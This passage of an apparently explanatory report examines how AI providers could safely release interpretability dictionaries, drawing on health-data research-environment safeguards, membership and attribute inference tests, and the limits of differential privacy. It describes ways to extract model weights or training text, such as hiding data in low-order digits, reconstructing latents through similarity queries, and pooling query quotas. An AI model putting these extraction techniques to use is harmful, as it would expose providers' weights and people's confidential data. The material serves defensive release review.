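They also tested attribute inference, in which the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to fill in the rest. In one demonstration, the attacker knew that a Member of Parliament was 62, diabetic, asthmatic and a smoker. The attacker tried different values for the missing entries, saw which made the model most confident, and learned that the MP was probably overweight with slightly high blood pressure. A model can also allow good guesses about people it has never seen, so the team divided the attack's success rate on training records by its success rate on other records. If an attack guesses correctly for 30% of training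 records and 20% of other records, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model reveals something about its training records beyond general patterns.

A literature search found no data breach caused by a trained model. This is weak evidence of safety because few people had released such models. The same limitation applies to dictionaries.

DARE UK recommends that researchers and staff discuss the risks before training and that staff hold back some records for later tests. During training, researchers can use software that restricts risky settings. Afterwards, staff should read the code, check the model file's size and format, simulate attacks, release the model under a licence, and list it in a public register.

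*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, which grew out of this software. SACRO-ML wraps standard training tools and warns researchers about risky choices, based on limits in a settings file that only the TRE can edit. It also detects when someone has changed a model's settings without retraining it, runs attacks on the model, and writes a report for the staff who decide on release.

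### How well the checks work

In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025), two of SACRO-ML's developers, tested whether checks that need less computation could replace some of the attacks. They trained decision trees, random forests and a related type of model on six datasets, with about 73,600 combinations of data and settings. They attacked each model with a leading membership inference method that requires training 100 comparison models.

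They found that the ranking of settings by risk carried over between datasets, even though GRAIMATTER had shown that the level of risk did not. Simple rules learned on one dataset identified the riskiest fifth of settings on the others with 91% to 95% accuracy on average, compared with 80% for calling every setting low-risk. Warning signs included deep trees and very small groups of records. Avoiding the risky settings usually reduced the trained models' accuracy little or not at all.

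Preen and Smith also checked the finished models for features such as groups with too few people. Nearly every model that failed these checks was vulnerable to the attack, but so were many that passed. The checks take little computation and can therefore justify refusing a model, but they can't show that one is safe.

The number of models that count as vulnerable also depends on the measure. When the attack was allowed to be wrong about only 1% of non-members, its success was statistically significant for 451 of the 73,600 combinations, well below the 5% that a test at this level could flag by chance. Another measure compares the records that the attack is most and least sure were used in training, and its results were almost always significant. A provider that tests a dictionary would need to choose its measure in advance so that it couldn't pick whichever one supported the decision it preferred.

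More recent work has focused on organising the checks. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) make 28 recommendations and say who is responsible for each, such as the researcher or the trusted research environment (TRE). They also sort projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. A provider could use similar tiers to approve probes quickly and reserve the full review for transcoders.

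### Applying the safeguards to a dictionary

Having the provider run approved training code gives the most protection against someone hiding stolen weights in the exported file. The provider can also keep a snapshot of the code and settings, as DARE UK recommends, so that someone can repeat the run if a problem appears later. But researchers would have to wait for the provider to review any new kind of dictionary, which could exclude the most original work.

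A fixed configuration works like SACRO-ML's settings file. Researchers would choose from the provider's published list of allowed sites, dictionary types, widths and sparsity levels. This mainly reduces weight leakage, because it stops someone from combining many slightly different dictionaries for one site. The provider should also choose the random seed. Researchers would have less room for trial and error. Preen and Smith's results suggest that the provider could base the list on tests with open models, where anyone can measure how much each setting leaks. The provider would still have to test the final dictionary on its own model.

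Reviewing the corpus protects confidential text, and using a public corpus avoids most of the risk of exposing it. The review should also look for text that would make the dictionary a copy of the model's activations. Ritchie and colleagues show that when a regression has only one or two yes-or-no variables, its coefficients are just the averages from a table, so a result that is supposed to be safe reveals the table's cells. A dictionary trained on only a few thousand distinct prompts could have a similar problem, because it would have enough latents to store their activations almost directly.

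Removing text about dangerous subjects from the corpus might also reduce capability leakage, because the dictionary would have fewer latents for them. But the dictionary would then be less useful to safety assessors, who often need to study those subjects.

Storing the dictionary at lower numerical precision reduces the maximum amount of weight data it could leak. Even at 8 bits per number, a dictionary of 131,072 latents could hold 6% of a 4-bit copy of the 70-billion-weight model. Rounding also destroys data that hostile code has hidden in the last digits. It does much less to hide what a dictionary with no hidden data reveals, because the angles between latents barely change. Rounding probably does little harm to the research, but latents near their thresholds may switch on or off, and the provider should measure this before release.

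Exporting fewer latents or sites reduces both weight and capability leakage. A transcoder for one layer imitates much less of the model than a full set of transcoders does. Reducing the number of latents helps less, since even the narrower transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined in Gemma 3 4B matched most of the MLP's neurons. Researchers would no longer be able to follow a computation across layers, and would probably lose rare features first.

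Some sites should be excluded entirely. Before the first layer, each activation is the fixed vector for one token. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so even without hostile code, a dictionary of 131,072 latents trained at that site could hold one latent per token and become a near-copy of the model's token table.

The rule against small table cells also suggests a safeguard for text. The provider could delete any latent that was active in fewer than, say, ten documents, because it might describe one person's conversation. In a run of 4 billion tokens, a latent would fall below that limit only if it was active less than once per 400 million tokens, assuming each occurrence was in a different document. The rule would therefore remove little of value from a large run, although a hidden behaviour could be that rare.

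DARE UK advises staff to question a model file that is nearly as large as its training data, a check that is harder to apply to a dictionary. In the earlier example, the dictionary is far smaller than the activations but only about four times smaller than the text they came from. The dictionary's size relative to the model's weights is a better guide for a provider.

The provider can test for each kind of leak before release. For confidential text, it could keep some documents out of training and check whether an attacker can tell them from the training documents. The method that Preen and Smith used would require about 100 comparison dictionaries. Training that many at the size Korznikov and colleagues used would take about 1,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $3,600 at the rental price given earlier. A company that trains frontier models could afford this, and it could train all the dictionaries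 on one set of stored activations.

To test for weight leakage, the provider could adapt the worst-case attack by giving a tester every weight matrix except one and measuring how much better the tester estimates the missing matrix with the dictionary than without it. A small improvement would not rule out better attacks in future, but a large one would be a clear reason to refuse the export. Review would delay research, and the provider could refuse an export after months of work. Ritchie and colleagues point out that requests to release models are rare, so each one can be reviewed in detail. Exports of dictionaries would probably be rare as well, at least at first.

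Contracts can forbid recipients from attacking the dictionary, training a rival model on it or passing it on. These terms discourage misuse of any kind of leaked information, but they don't remove any information from the file. A licence that bans sharing also prevents other researchers from checking the work, which removes one of the main reasons to export a dictionary.

### Keeping the dictionary inside

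The strictest option is to keep the dictionary on the provider's computers and let researchers send queries to it. DARE UK recommends a similar arrangement when a health model isn't safe enough to release. The TRE or another trusted body hosts the model, limits who can use it and how often, and logs the queries to spot attacks. Outside security testers try to get round the limits. The GRAIMATTER team had not studied these controls in detail and advised caution, partly because several users could pool their query allowances.

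A researcher might ask which passages most activate a dictionary latent, how strongly the latent responds to a new sentence, or how similar two latents are. The provider would disclose only the answers, which greatly reduces weight leakage because the latents' directions stay with the provider.

The answers still need limits, because a company could use the latents' values as training targets for a rival model. At 165 bytes per token, returning every active latent's value for a million tokens would produce 165 MB. Returning only a yes or no for each token about one chosen latent would produce 125 KB, about 1,300 times less, and would be enough to test most claims about a single latent.

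Someone could also use similarity questions to reconstruct the whole dictionary, apart from a rotation, by learning the angle between every latent and 8,192 suitable reference latents. This would reveal as much as a rotated export does. But for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it would take about 1.07 billion answers, or nearly 300 years at 10,000 answers a day.

With a query service, researchers could not run analyses the provider hadn't anticipated, and they would depend on the provider to keep the service running. They would also have to trust that the answers came from the dictionary the provider described. But they could test latents on new text, so for many purposes a query service may be both safer and more useful than an export.

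### Why differential privacy doesn't protect the weights

The comparison with health data doesn't fully hold, because a TRE protects the records used in training, while a closed provider mainly wants to protect the model that turned its training text into activations. The provider may also want to protect the text. Methods that hide one record among many don't hide the model, because the model shapes every activation.

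Differential privacy is the clearest case. It limits how much any one training record can change the result, usually by adding random noise. Suppose that an outsider knows every record except one, which could be A or B. The training method is differentially private if, for any set S of possible results,

P(result in S, using A) ≤ e^ε · P(result in S, using B) + δ

and the same holds with A and B swapped. Small values of ε and δ give strong protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no result is more than about 11% likelier with one record than with the other.

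Suppose a model has a single secret weight, w = 3, which turns each text's input x, between 0 and 1, into the activation 3x. The provider runs 1,000 texts whose average input is 0.5 and wants to publish the average activation, 1.5. Changing one text can move that average by at most 3/1,000, or 0.003. Adding random noise of about that size hides any one text with ε = 1, so the provider might publish 1.504.

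The outsider still doesn't know which text was A or B. But they know the other 999 texts, so they know the average input is almost exactly 0.5. Dividing 1.504 by 0.5 gives 3.008, which is within 0.3% of the secret weight.

A larger corpus leaves the weights less protected. With a million texts, each one matters less, so the provider needs only a thousandth of the noise to hide it, and an outsider's estimate of the weight becomes correspondingly more precise.

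DARE UK explains that a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to Nε for a group of N records. Changing the weight in the example would change all 1,000 activations, so the limit would be e^1000, which offers no protection. To hide the weight, the provider would have to add noise about as large as the average activation. For a real dictionary, full protection would mean that almost any other model could have produced the same file, so researchers could learn almost nothing from it about the model they wanted to study.

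Differential privacy can still be useful when the corpus contains confidential text. The provider would need to protect whole documents, or all of one customer's conversations, because a single document supplies many activations. The noise would probably damage rare latents most, because they depend on few examples. DARE UK warns that strong privacy settings can make models much less accurate, and that ordinary measures against memorisation sometimes offer a better compromise between privacy and accuracy.

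The two settings also differ in who decides what to release. A TRE is usually an intermediary between researchers and patients, with little to gain from refusing to release a harmless model. An AI provider making the same decision owns the model and may be embarrassed by the research. DARE UK wants members of the public involved in approving projects. An independent reviewer who could see a dictionary's test results would serve a similar purpose, because the provider would find it harder to present a commercial objection as a security risk.

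### Proposals for AI evaluations and audits

Two proposals for outside scrutiny of AI companies also deal with what may leave a secure environment. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) recommends several protections for the results of remote tests, mainly with performance figures and reports on bias in mind. One is differential privacy, which is meant to stop outsiders from using the results to infer training examples or the model's structure. It is suited to protecting training data, but the single-weight example shows why it wouldn't reliably hide the model's structure.

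Tlaie and Farrell's suggestion of zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, is more promising for a dictionary that stays inside. A provider could commit to a particular dictionary and then prove that a reported score or query answer came from it. This would address the problem of trust in a query service, although Tlaie and Farrell say it is not yet clear whether the method can handle the largest language models.

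They also recommend limiting network bandwidth, which makes large thefts slower and easier to detect, and using confidentiality agreements with clear penalties. They add that these agreements should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. For dictionary research, that would mean a contract could stop someone from publishing a latent's direction but not from reporting a danger they found through it.

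*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes giving different readers different versions of a result. Some members of an audit team would see the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The same approach could let a few auditors inspect a dictionary's directions and test them on the model, while everyone else reads descriptions of the latents.

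The same proposal includes using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. A provider could have a model describe each latent from the passages that activate it, and release only the descriptions. That would protect the text and reveal very little about the weights. But such descriptions are often wrong or incomplete, and a reader without the passages couldn't tell which ones to doubt. The on-site auditors would need to check a random sample and publish the error rate with the descriptions.
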